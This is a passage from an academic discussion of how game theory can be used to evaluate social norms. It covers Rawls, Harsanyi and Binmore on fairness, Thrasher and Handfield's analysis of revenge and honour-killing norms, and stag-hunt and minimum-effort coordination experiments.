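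Harsanyi then applies the difference principle to a case in which a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient should get it because he is worse off. Harsanyi thinks that under both common sense and utilitarianism, the other patient should get it because it would restore him to normal health.

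Rawls held that helping one person at another's expense because it does more good treats the second person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that this phrase properly describes using someone's body or abilities without concern for their interests, not denying them resources to which they had no prior claim. If denying someone resources did count, the difference principle would also treat the patient who could have recovered merely as a means. Rawls also warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere. Harsanyi agrees that the two theories mostly give similar advice in practice, but says that a counterexample to a theory's most basic principle cannot be minor.

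These examples are persuasive against maximin as a general rule. Applied to norms, it would rank A above an equilibrium of (1,000, 4.9). But a person can reject maximin without ranking norms by the sum of their payoffs. Suppose a person behind the veil gives weight w to the worse position and 1 − w to the better one. B is then worth 3w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 6w, and A is worth 5. B is better only if w is below two-thirds. Harsanyi sets w at one half, while maximin sets it at 1, so a person could be much less cautious than Rawls supposed and still choose A.

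Philosophers still disagree about how much weight to give the worst-off. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute to the continuity axiom, a standard assumption about rational choice. It requires that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Maximin violates this axiom, because someone who follows it would choose a certain 5 over any gamble between 9 and 3, even if the chance of getting 3 were one in a million. Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that gives extra weight to the worst-off without ignoring everyone else. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that her argument relies on giving people in the original position information incompatible with the impartiality she builds into that position.

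### When nobody enforces the bargain

The game theorist Ken Binmore treats the original position, an idea from moral philosophy, as a description of ordinary behaviour. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argues that people use a version of it without noticing when they decide who goes through a door first or who washes the dishes. He thinks a sense of fairness evolved as a way of choosing peacefully among the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

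He traces it to food sharing. Vampire bats die if they go several nights without feeding, and they regurgitate blood for hungry roostmates, especially those that have helped them before. Sharing works as insurance for bats and for human foragers, since those who share don't know who will go hungry next, much as a person behind the veil doesn't know which position they will occupy.

Binmore sides with Harsanyi on rational choice, but he rejects Harsanyi and Rawls's shared assumption that people will stick to the agreement they would have made behind the veil. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 3, and Eve loses. Once they are in the equilibrium where she gets 3, she can't gain by departing from it alone. But she can dispute the toss or demand another one. If nobody can hold her to the result, the procedure for choosing an equilibrium must also be one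 that nobody has a reason to cheat on.

Binmore concludes that the right standard depends on enforcement. If an outside power makes people keep to the agreement, Harsanyi's argument works and fairness norms will be utilitarian. Without one, they will follow the egalitarian bargaining solution. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two players' payoffs, s₁ and s₂ what they had before the agreement, and w₁ and w₂ two numbers that represent how worthy the society considers each of them. The solution is the best feasible outcome for which

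(x₁ − s₁)/w₁ = (x₂ − s₂)/w₂.

If both started with 2 and have equal worth, A fits, because each gains 3. C also fits, but both gain less. B does not fit, because one gains 7 and the other gains 1. This is close to Rawls's conclusion, and applying the difference principle to gains divided by worth gives the same result.

The answer changes if the society considers one player worthier than the other. If it rates the first as seven times as worthy as the second, B becomes the fair outcome. Binmore accepts this, and gives the example of a poor relative at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who would have been in trouble for taking a generous helping of a favourite dish. He also expects ideas of worth to shift over time until the fair outcome is the one that rational bargaining would produce. In his view, fairness is a way of balancing power and cannot replace it. His account may well explain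 what people call fair, but it gives them little basis for criticising a norm, because an inequality that reflects bargaining power would eventually come to count as fair.

Binmore cites as evidence experiments in which people tend to divide gains in proportion to each person's perceived worth, and hunter-gatherer societies on several continents that shared food, especially meat, very equally and had no bosses. The hunter-gatherer evidence doesn't fit his theory neatly. He says that foragers comply mainly because others will punish them if they don't, but elsewhere he counts strong peer pressure as outside enforcement, which by his theory should have produced utilitarian norms. He could reply that punishment by equals is part of the equilibrium, since punishers also need a reason to punish, but then he shouldn't count peer pressure as outside enforcement.

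Enforcement affects which norms a group can compare. In *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy*, the state's role is to enforce the laws people would make for themselves under ideally fair conditions. A rule that draws lots to decide who gets 9 and who gets 3 might last under such a state, but in a small band without one, the losers might try to renegotiate after every draw.

### Thrasher's comparison with feasible alternatives

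The standards so far score every outcome, whatever society it occurs in. Thrasher (2018), in *Evaluating Bad Norms*, argues for comparing norms more locally. He asks how to judge norms such as revenge and honour killing, which outsiders find cruel and wasteful but many people living under them regard as authoritative.

Thrasher sets three requirements for a method of evaluating norms. It must be able to sort better norms from worse ones, it must be possible to put into practice and test, and it must not be parochial, as it would be if it judged every society by the evaluator's own customs. He examines and rejects several other standards before proposing his own method.

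Harm, efficiency and welfare are candidates for a global standard, one that applies to every society, but the earlier examples show a problem with each. Almost any norm with a sanction harms someone, even if the group benefits. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty of 3 harmed whoever broke the norm, but it made cooperation possible and left the group better off. Pareto efficiency is too permissive, because it rules out C but accepts both A and B. A measure of welfare can rank A and B, but only after someone has decided how to weigh one person's welfare against another's, and societies disagree about that.

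Thrasher proposes what he calls a comparative-functional analysis. He first asks what game the norm solves, meaning what recurring problem it helps people deal with. He then asks which other norms would solve the same problem and are feasible for the same people. If one of them would do so with fewer drawbacks, the existing norm is worse. He concludes that norms are "better" and "worse" rather than good and bad.

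In the game of chicken, a public coin and private signals both prevent crashes, but private signals give both drivers higher payoffs, so they are the better norm wherever someone can supply them. Pareto's standard is enough to rank two norms when both people do better under the same one. If each person does better under a different norm, ranking them requires a welfare function. Comparing only feasible norms requires one less often than a global standard does, because most of the outcomes a global standard would have to rank are not available to the group.

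### Revenge and honour killing

Thrasher and Toby Handfield used the same approach to study honour norms. Revenge norms require people to retaliate against outsiders who insult or attack them or their relatives. *Honor and Violence* (Thrasher and Handfield 2018) explains these norms as a way of deterring attacks where there is no effective government. It uses a model that the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson developed to explain price wars.

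In this model, a challenger decides whether to encroach on an incumbent, who then fights or gives in. The challenger gets b, a number between 0 and 1, if the incumbent gives in, and b − 1 if the incumbent fights. The challenger therefore gains on average from encroaching only when the chance of a fight is below b. A few incumbents are tough and prefer fighting, but most are weak and would give in if there were only one encounter. But if many encounters lie ahead, an incumbent who gives in is revealed as weak, and challengers will encroach at every later opportunity. Weak incumbents therefore fight too, and challengers can't tell them from tough ones.

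On this account, people have honour as long as they have not shown weakness. This explains why the two sides in a feud take turns. After an attack, only the attacked family's honour is in doubt, so only that family has a reason to strike next. Thrasher and Handfield also cite David Skarbek's work on American prisons. The older norms among prisoners depended on small communities whose members met often, and broke down when the prison population grew. Gangs then took over protecting inmates and guaranteeing their debts. This supports the claim that people adopt honour norms when they need deterrence and nobody else provides it. A revenge norm may be an improvement on no deterrence at all, but Thrasher and Handfield think the property rights of a modern state are almost certainly better where they are available.

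Honour killing needs a different explanation because the victim belongs to the killers' own family. She is usually a woman whose relatives believe that she has broken strict rules about sex. Thrasher and Handfield treat the killing as a signal to other families. In societies where marriages are important alliances, a scandal about one woman damages the marriage prospects of her sisters and cousins. A family that inflicts a terrible loss on itself shows that it doesn't expect to have to do so again, because a family that expected more scandals couldn't bear the repeated losses.

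In their model, a bride is "chaste" if she complies with the rules, and the husband's family can't observe whether she does. A marriage is worth 1 to a chaste bride's family but only b, again between 0 and 1, to an unchaste bride's family, because the truth may come out later. If sending the signal lowers a family's payoff by c, and c is between b and 1, only the families of chaste brides have a reason to send it. The husband's family gets 1 from marrying a chaste bride, 0 from marrying an unchaste one, and a from refusing.

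Whether this helps the families depends on how many brides are chaste. The table uses a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.7, and leaves out the possibility that a bride's secret is discovered before the wedding.

| Chance that a bride is chaste | Signal in use | Chaste bride's family | Unchaste bride's family | Husband's family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
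| 0.8 | No | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

When the chance is 0.4, husbands' families refuse every marriage unless they have a signal, so the signal makes some marriages possible and is a Pareto improvement for the families. When the chance is 0.8, husbands' families would accept every bride without a signal, so using one slightly benefits husbands' families and hurts all the brides' families. Thrasher and Handfield suggest that honour killing became established in a high-risk setting and persisted after the risk fell. A family that abandoned it alone would still lose marriages, because others expect the signal.

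But the table has no column for the woman who is killed, because it treats families rather than individuals as the players. The favourable result in the second row depends on that choice. Thrasher and Handfield acknowledge that better marriage prospects for her cousins hardly compensate her, and they call the practice an injustice to its victims. If we count her as a member of the group, the norm is not a Pareto improvement at any level of risk.

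The model also allows for better alternatives, since it requires only that the family bear a loss of the right size. A large payment could in principle carry the same information without anyone's death. Thrasher and Handfield accept that other signals are possible, but point out that killing also deters other relatives and permanently removes the source of the scandal. They think it may be more effective to undermine the idea of chastity the signal depends on, as campaigners did with the ideas behind foot-binding.

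### Who decides what is feasible

The result of a comparison depends on which alternatives are included. Adding turn-taking to A, B and C showed how much one more alternative can change the result. People who benefit from a norm have an interest in saying that nothing else would work, while critics can always imagine an alternative that no society has managed to sustain.

Feasibility is partly a matter of fact. An alternative must be an equilibrium for the people concerned, given what they can observe and enforce. Courts are a feasible alternative to feuding in a modern city, but not among herders with no state. The claim that an alternative is feasible is more plausible if people with a similar problem already use it. Thrasher and Handfield compare honour killing with the way professional associations expel members for misconduct. Clients can't easily judge a doctor or lawyer, so an association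 earns its reputation by accepting the publicity and legal disputes that an expulsion brings. The problem has a similar structure, but the solution doesn't involve violence.

This test can't settle disputes about alternatives that nobody has tried, so a judgement that a norm is the best available should be provisional. A feasible alternative may also be hard to reach. A society that didn't demand proof of chastity would be at a better equilibrium, according to Thrasher and Handfield, but any single family that stopped conforming would probably suffer for it. That risk explains why the worse norm lasts, but it isn't an argument for the norm.

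### Whether a norm has a single function

Thrasher's method also requires us to identify what a norm is for, as duels illustrate. Thrasher and Handfield favour Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed's explanation that duels tested whether a man had enough standing to be trusted with political patronage. Only someone with a great deal to gain from patronage would risk his life over a trivial insult. Duels look like revenge because they followed insults, but the European aristocrats who fought them already had fairly secure property, and so had less need to deter attacks. If duels had served as a deterrent, courts and police could have replaced them, whereas on Allen and Reed's account courts were no substitute. Duels declined when governments began to appoint officials on merit.

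Rival accounts of a norm's function make different predictions. Allen and Reed can explain why duellists used inaccurate pistols, which made the result resemble a lottery. Such pistols would have been a poor choice if duels were meant to test who was dangerous. Thrasher and Handfield argue that if honour killing served only to deter other relatives, the family could keep it private, but most recorded killers wanted their community to know. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the killings that families succeeded in hiding, which Thrasher and Handfield themselves mention, are the least likely to be on record.

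A norm may also no longer have a function. Thrasher and Handfield cite studies of the American South, where a culture of honour outlasted the conditions that produced it. A norm's existence is therefore poor evidence that it is still useful. If a norm has several functions, a replacement should perform all the ones people still need for the comparison to be fair.

A norm can serve a function without being good. In *Two of a Kind*, Handfield and Thrasher class honour norms as a species of morality because, like other moral norms, they give people assurance about one another and stabilise cooperation. If that is right, honour norms should be compared with rules of honesty or promise-keeping, but they could still be worse.

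### Preferences that a norm has shaped

People who grow up under a norm often come to like it. Suppose C's members are so attached to their customs that living by them is worth an extra 2 to each member. They now rate C at 6 and A at 5, while people who grew up under A still rate C at 4. If we judge by the preferences people already have, each group's own norm is better by its members' ratings. A norm could then count as better simply because people raised under it become attached to it.

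One solution is to judge both norms by both sets of preferences. If the attachment to C is worth only 0.5, C's members rate it at 4.5 and both groups prefer A, so we can say that A is better without choosing between the two sets. If the attachment is worth more than 1, the groups disagree and the comparison has no clear result. We could then ignore the attachment and count only what people want under either norm, such as food or safety. But someone has to decide what to count, which risks the parochialism that Thrasher wanted to avoid.

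Many preferences that seem to support a norm are easier to deal with because they depend on what other people prefer. Thrasher and Handfield point out that parents in a marriage market want a daughter-in-law whom others will regard as desirable, because this affects how others will see their grandchildren. If everyone else stopped caring about chastity, many of these parents would too. Their preference gives them a reason to conform while the norm lasts, but it doesn't show that they would choose the norm if they could change everyone's behaviour at once, which is the choice that matters when we compare equilibria.

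### People outside the group

A norm can be good for the group that follows it and bad for everyone else. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs 2 per unit to make, and customers buy 10 − p units at price p. If the firms compete until the price falls to 2, they make no profit, and their customers gain 32 in total, measured as the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they actually paid. If both firms follow a norm of charging 6, they sell 4 units for a total profit of 16, or 8 each, and the customers' gain falls to 8.

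Like cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this norm can be an equilibrium. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes nearly all of the joint profit of 16 once, but then earns nothing if the other responds by competing in every later round. Keeping to the norm is at least as profitable if the chance of a further round is one half or more. For the firms, the norm is a Pareto improvement over competition. If we apply Thrasher's method to the firms alone, we approve of the norm because it solves their problem and few alternatives would solve it better.

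The obvious reply is to count everyone whose payoff the norm affects. Under the cartel, the customers lose 24 and the firms gain 16, so the total falls from 32 to 24. In principle, the customers could pay the firms 20 to compete, and both would be better off. A person behind Harsanyi's veil, with an equal chance of being any of the firms or customers, would also choose competition.

Even then, the choice of standard matters. If there are 100 identical customers, each gains 0.32 under competition and 0.08 under the cartel. The lowest payoff is 0 under competition, which the firms get, and 0.08 under the cartel, which the customers get, so judging by the lowest payoff favours the cartel. This result is misleading because the payoffs measure gains from one market, not how well off anyone is overall. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it can give strange answers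 when we apply it to a single game.

Including everyone affected also changes the question from which norm is better for the firms to which is better for the market as a whole. These judgements should be kept separate because every group has some interests that conflict with those of outsiders. The pricing norm is better than competition for the firms but worse for the market as a whole. Someone deciding whether to permit it needs to know how it affects the whole market, while someone predicting whether the firms will keep to it needs to know how it affects the firms.

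## Whether a group will reach the better equilibrium

A norm may allow an excellent equilibrium that the group never reaches. The stag hunt, used earlier to test Lewis's definition of convention, is the standard game for studying this problem. In this version there are two hunters, a hare is worth 3, and each hunter's share of a stag is worth 4.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
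| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The hunters are in equilibrium if they both hunt stag or if they both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning both hunters do better in it, so here we don't need to choose between welfare functions. We only need to know whether the hunters will reach it.

### How many others must hunt stag

Suppose the members of a large group pair off at random for each hunt. If a share p of them hunt stag, a stag hunter earns 4p on average, while a hare hunter always earns 3. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only when p is above 3/4.

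Suppose people notice which choice has the higher payoff and gradually switch to it. If 80% of the group hunt stag at first, everyone will end up hunting stag, but if only 70% do, everyone will end up hunting hare. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a group's learning or adjustment leads to it. Here the stag equilibrium's basin covers starting shares of stag hunters above 3/4, and the hare equilibrium's basin covers those below. If every starting share is equally likely, the group has a one in four chance of ending up hunting stag, and each member's expected eventual payoff is 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 3 = 3.25.

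The hare equilibrium is also risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-by-two coordination game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Here, hunting stag would earn 2 on average and hunting hare would earn 3. The risk-dominant equilibrium in such a game always has the larger basin, because a group that starts evenly divided will move towards it.

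### A norm that compensates the lone hunter

Now suppose the group adopts a norm that a hare hunter must pay 1 to a partner left hunting stag alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Hare | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |

The payoffs at both equilibria stay the same, because nobody owes anything when the two hunters do the same thing. But a stag hunter now earns 4p + (1 − p) on average and a hare hunter earns 2p + 3(1 − p), so stag is the better choice whenever p is above 1/2. The average result from a random start rises from 3.25 to 3.5, only because more starting points now lead to the better equilibrium.

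A payment of t lowers the threshold to (3 − t)/4. With a payment of 1.5, the threshold is 3/8, stag becomes risk-dominant, and the average result rises to 3.625. If the payment were above 3, hunting hare together would no longer be an equilibrium, because either hunter could do better by switching to stag and collecting the payment.

Compensation works better than a fine of the same size because a fine makes hunting hare less attractive but doesn't protect the person who risks hunting stag. If the hare hunter lost 1 but the abandoned partner received nothing, the threshold would fall only to 3/5. Lowering it to 1/2 would require a fine of 2.

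Someone would have to enforce the payment, because a hare hunter who owes 1 is better off keeping it. In a group that already hunts stag, the other members could refuse to hunt with anyone who didn't pay. Those shut out would have to hunt hare and would lose 1 per hunt, so after two hunts they would have lost more than they owed. But this threat wouldn't work in a group where everyone hunts hare, because nobody there needs a partner. The group that most needs the norm would therefore need another enforcer, such as a chief who can seize property or hold a deposit from each hunter. The enforcer would also have to find out who abandoned whom, which may be difficult in a forest.

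### An expression for the value of a norm

One way to write down the idea that a better norm leads a group more reliably to a better equilibrium is

V(N) = Σₛ P(s) Σₑ P(e | s, N) W(e) − C(N).

N is the norm, s is a situation the group may face, and P(s) is the chance that it arises. P(e | s, N) is the chance that the group settles in equilibrium e in that situation under the norm. W(e) is the chosen welfare function's score for that equilibrium, and C(N) is the cost of enforcement. This expression summarizes the idea and is not an established formula.

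In the stag hunt, a payment of 1 raises the first part of the expression from 3.25 to 3.5 per hunter. The norm is therefore worth having if enforcement lowers the payoff by less than 0.25 per hunter per hunt.

That result assumes every starting share is equally likely. If we know that 60% of the group will start by hunting stag, the norm raises the eventual payoff from 3 to 4, and would be worth having even if enforcement reduced payoffs by much more. If 90% will start with stag, the group settles on stag even without the norm, and if only 40% will, it settles on hare despite the norm. In both cases, enforcement lowers payoffs without changing which equilibrium the group reaches. So two groups with identical payoffs can differ in whether they benefit from the same norm.

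The expression also leaves out what people earn before they settle, which could matter if settling takes a long time. Because it is an average, it gives the same score to a norm that leads to a payoff of 4 or 3 with equal odds and to one that guarantees 3.5.

### Counting mistakes

The chance of reaching each equilibrium is the hardest part of the expression to estimate. One approach is to ask where a group would spend its time if it played for so long that its starting point no longer mattered. But in the model above, a group that reaches an equilibrium stays there forever. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied what happens if people keep making occasional mistakes.

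*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) sets out a standard version of the model. Everyone plays against everyone else. From time to time, each person chooses the best response to what the others are currently doing, but with a small probability ε does something else by mistake.

In a group of 100 hunters with the original payoffs, all hunting stag, each has 99 possible partners and should keep hunting stag only if at least 75 of them do. If 25 hunters switch to hare by mistake, each of the other 75 sees only 74 others hunting stag and has reason to switch too, so 25 mistakes are enough to move the group out of the stag equilibrium. If the group starts in the hare equilibrium, 75 hunters must switch to stag by mistake before the other 25 have reason to follow.

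When mistakes are rare, 75 at once are far less likely than 25. The population will eventually move in both directions, but it will stay much longer in the hare equilibrium. As ε approaches zero, the long-run share of time it spends there approaches 100%, which is what it means for the hare equilibrium to be stochastically stable.

The table shows how the compensation norm changes the count.

| Payment to a lone stag hunter | Share needed for stag to pay | Average from a random start | Mistakes needed to leave stag | Mistakes needed to leave hare |
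|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 3.25 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 3/8 | 3.625 | 62 | 38 |

With a payment of 1.5, the stag equilibrium becomes the stochastically stable one. This fairly small change in the norm reverses the long-run prediction, but it raises the average from a random start by only 0.375.

H. Peyton Young published a similar result in 1993 using a different model, which Weidenholzer also describes. The model has a separate population for each role, such as buyers and sellers. In each period, one member of each population plays the game after seeing a sample of recent plays. In two-by-two coordination games, these populations also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

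The long run can favour the poorer equilibrium because the number of mistakes needed to switch equilibria depends only on the threshold. A more valuable stag lowers the threshold, but the long run favours stag hunting only if a stag is worth more than 6 to each hunter, twice as much as a hare. If it were worth 5.9, the hunters would still spend almost all their time hunting hares and get about half of what they could have had. A compensation payment of 1.5 lowers the threshold by as much as raising the value of the stag from 4 to 8.

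### How long the long run takes

A group may not last long enough for the prediction to matter. Suppose hunters make mistakes 1% of the time and correct them before the next hunt. The chance that at least 25 of 100 hunters make a mistake on the same hunt is about one in 10²⁷. A group that had hunted every day since the universe began would have hunted only about 5 × 10¹² times.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines what people do in a large population where anyone may meet anyone else. Weidenholzer mentions the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient. It has so many users that independent mistakes are very unlikely to replace it within a reasonable time. The starting point of such a group is a better guide to its behavior than stochastic stability is. A minority that acts together could change the group's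 norm sooner than independent mistakes would.

The prediction becomes much more relevant if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle, and each hunts equally often with the person on either side. With the original payoffs, someone who has one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare averages 2 from stag and 3 from hare. A single mistaken hare hunter can therefore lead both neighbours to switch, and their neighbours may then do the same, until the whole circle is hunting hare. The mistake may instead die out if the hunter corrects it before anyone else reacts. But with 100 hunters and a 1% mistake rate, we should expect about one new mistake per hunt.

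Getting back to stag is much harder, because any two neighboring hare hunters have no reason to switch, and hare hunting can spread again from them. Breaking up every such pair would take at least 50 mistakes. The circle therefore reaches the poorer equilibrium quickly and is very unlikely to leave it.

With a compensation payment of 1.5, stag hunting spreads instead, because a hunter with one neighbour of each kind averages 2.75 from stag and 2.25 from hare. The threshold in a circle like this is 1, so raising the payment from 0.9 to 1.1 would make stag hunting spread instead of hare hunting. But where people meet at random, each increase in the payment enlarges the basin a little.

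*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment that found a similar difference between fixed groups and neighbours. Participants repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while participants who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

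### Whether mistakes are equally likely everywhere

The counting argument assumes that people make mistakes at the same rate whatever equilibrium they are in. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, show how much its conclusion depends on this assumption. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. The second action is better once more than 40% of the others choose it, so a large population leaves the better equilibrium when about 40% of people make mistakes, and the worse one when about 60% do. If the mistake rate is the same in both equilibria, the population ends up in the worse one, where each person gets 6.

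Many economists interpret mistakes as experiments, or attempts to find something that pays better. People who are getting 6 have more reason to experiment than people who are already getting 8, the highest payoff in the game. Suppose the mistake rate is ε in the basin of the worse equilibrium and εᵃ in the basin of the better one, where a is greater than 1. Bergin and Lipman show that in a large population the prediction reverses in favor of the better equilibrium once a is above 3/2. It takes fewer mistakes to leave the better equilibrium, because its basin is smaller, but each of those mistakes is much less likely.

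In the stag hunt, the gap would have to be larger. Leaving the stag equilibrium takes 25 mistakes and leaving the hare equilibrium takes 75, so a would have to exceed 3. If dissatisfied hare hunters experimented 1% of the time, contented stag hunters would have to make mistakes less than once in a million hunts. Making stag hunters' mistakes ten times rarer than hare hunters' experiments would not change the long-run result, because a fixed ratio stops mattering as all mistakes become very rare.

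Bergin and Lipman also prove that, by choosing suitable mistake rates for different states, we can bring the population's long-run behaviour as close as we like to any long-run pattern that would be possible without mistakes. Adding mistakes therefore produces a prediction only if we also have a theory of why people make them.

This objection is weaker when people interact only with their neighbours. Weidenholzer cites Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi's argument that a practice able to spread from a small cluster will usually win in a large enough population, regardless of how mistakes arise. In the circle of 100, one mistake can start the spread of hare hunting, but reversing it takes at least 50, so *a* would have to be about 50 or more to change the result.

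A third objection, from Kim and Wong, is that adding an action nobody would choose deliberately can also change the result. Suppose hunters could beat a drum. Drumming always leaves the drummer worse off than hunting would, but it drives so much game towards stag hunters that meeting a drummer is worth 1,000 to them. If one person in a group of 100 hare hunters drums by mistake, stag hunting is worth about 10 on average to the others. That single mistake could lead the group to switch from hare to stag. The value of 1,000 is unrealistically large, but the example shows that the prediction can depend on actions that a model leaves out because nobody takes them.

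How people learn also matters. Weidenholzer reports that groups can reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium if people copy whoever did best instead of working out the best response. For example, if two people hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet in a group that hunts hare, they get 4 each while everyone else gets 3. Anyone who copies the most successful hunter will then switch to stag without considering how unlikely they are to find a partner.

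### The minimum-effort experiments

In the late 1980s, three economists tested whether people would coordinate on an equilibrium that everyone prefers. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used a game that resembles a stag hunt with many hunters and seven levels of effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. After each round, the experimenters announced only the lowest number, and each student earned, in cents,

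60 + 20 × (lowest number in the group) − 10 × (own number).

If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because going higher costs a student 10 cents per step without raising the group's minimum, and going lower reduces that minimum. The equilibrium at 7 is payoff-dominant, meaning that everyone earns more there than at any other equilibrium. Crawford notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection gives priority to payoff dominance and so predicts that everyone will choose 7.

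The students' first choices varied widely, but their effort soon fell. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing 1, the lowest effort. In all seven large groups, at least one student chose 1 in every round after the third.

The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 was never worse than any other choice. 84% of the students chose 7 immediately, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. But when the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. Seeing that they could all choose 7 was not enough to keep the students doing so once a single low choice could again leave everyone else worse off.

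Pairs did much better, with 12 out of 14 reaching the best equilibrium when the same two people played together repeatedly. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects the results of several such experiments, most of which appear below. The last column, calculated from the payoffs above, shows how likely each of the other members must be to choose 7 for 7 to be a better choice than 1, assuming that each chooses either 1 or 7 independently.

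| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five | Confidence needed in each other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | about 95% |

Whatever the group's size, the chance that everyone else will choose 7 has to be at least one half. This requires being 50% sure of the other person in a pair, but 95% sure of each of the other 14 people in a group of 15. The payoffs don't change with the size of the group, but the basin of the best equilibrium shrinks rapidly as the group grows. A norm that works in a family may therefore fail in a village, even if the villagers are just as trustworthy.

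A group's starting point can strongly affect where it ends up. In a related experiment by the same economists, groups of nine played a game in which earnings depended on the median choice, so one person's low choice could not ruin the result for everyone. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, report that these groups had trouble moving away from their first-round median and reached neither the best equilibrium nor the safest one.

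### What helps groups coordinate

Devetag and Ortmann review attempts to reproduce these failures and conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Several teams confirmed the collapse in the minimum-effort game with groups of 6 to 14. But other experiments found that groups coordinated better when the best equilibrium paid more or effort cost less. These results fit the threshold account. In the minimum-effort game, choosing 7 beats choosing 1 when the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is greater than the cost of a unit of effort divided by the benefit of raising the minimum by one. Making effort cheaper lowers that threshold without changing which outcomes are equilibria.

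Communication can also help. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player stag hunt in which both players got 1,000 points if they chose the risky action, while the safe action always paid 800. The risky action was worth choosing only if the other player was more than 80% likely to choose it too. Players often failed to coordinate when they could not communicate, and some still failed when only one could send a message. When both could, the failures disappeared. But Weber notes that large groups struggle to coordinate even when they can communicate, so Devetag and Ortmann's optimistic conclusion seems more convincing for small groups.

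Weber wondered how large firms and communities manage to coordinate when large groups in the laboratory don't. To test whether they do it by starting small, he used the minimum-effort game with all payments reduced by 40 cents. Five groups started with 12 members, and in all five the lowest choice fell to 1. Other groups started with two members and grew to 12, usually by adding one person at a time on a schedule that everyone knew.

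In nine of the growing groups, newcomers knew the lowest choice in every earlier round. When these groups first reached 12 members, the lowest choice was 7 in three of them, 1 in another three, and between 3 and 5 in the rest. In three other groups, newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1 in all three by the time they had eight members. Growing slowly was therefore not enough, and newcomers also needed to know what the group had achieved.

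The evidence is promising but limited, since there were few groups. When Weber treated each group as a single observation, the difference between the informed growing groups and those that started large was only weakly significant (p ≈ 0.1, one-tailed). Growth could also create a bad precedent. In one of the informed groups, the lowest choice fell by 1 as new members joined, and people came to expect this and lowered their choices in advance. In a separate experiment, Weber had four participants act as managers who decided how fast to add members. All four added them too fast at first, and the lowest choice dropped. Two started again more slowly and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest choices were 6 and 7.

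Existing relationships may help a group in some of the same ways as a shared history. In *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, which included a preregistered replication, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) measured how close the members of a group felt to one another. More cohesive groups were more likely to reach better equilibria in minimum-effort games. The main reason appears to be that their members' beliefs about what the others would do differed from those in less cohesive groups, not that they cared more about one another's payoffs. In terms of the stag hunt, cohesion gives a group a better starting point without changing the threshold.

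Groups can also do better when people choose whom to deal with. In the models that Weidenholzer reviews, a stag hunter who keeps meeting hare hunters can move elsewhere instead of giving up on stag. Places where people hunt stag then attract newcomers, and the others empty. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011) reports experiments with a minimum-effort game in which participants could choose their partners. They reached the best equilibrium whatever the size of the group, and welfare was 40 to 60% higher than when they could not choose. But this depends on people being free to move. Weidenholzer cites a model in which some can't, and those left behind may remain in the worse equilibrium while everyone else is in the better one.

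## Whether cooperation survives mistakes, and what enforcement costs

A group in a good equilibrium still has to respond to mistakes, such as when someone forgets a promise or an onlooker misreads what happened. Researchers have studied this problem most systematically for norms that tell people to help those with a good reputation. They call the mechanism indirect reciprocity, because the person who repays your help need not be the person you helped. The simplest models allow so few rules for assigning reputations that a computer can try them all.

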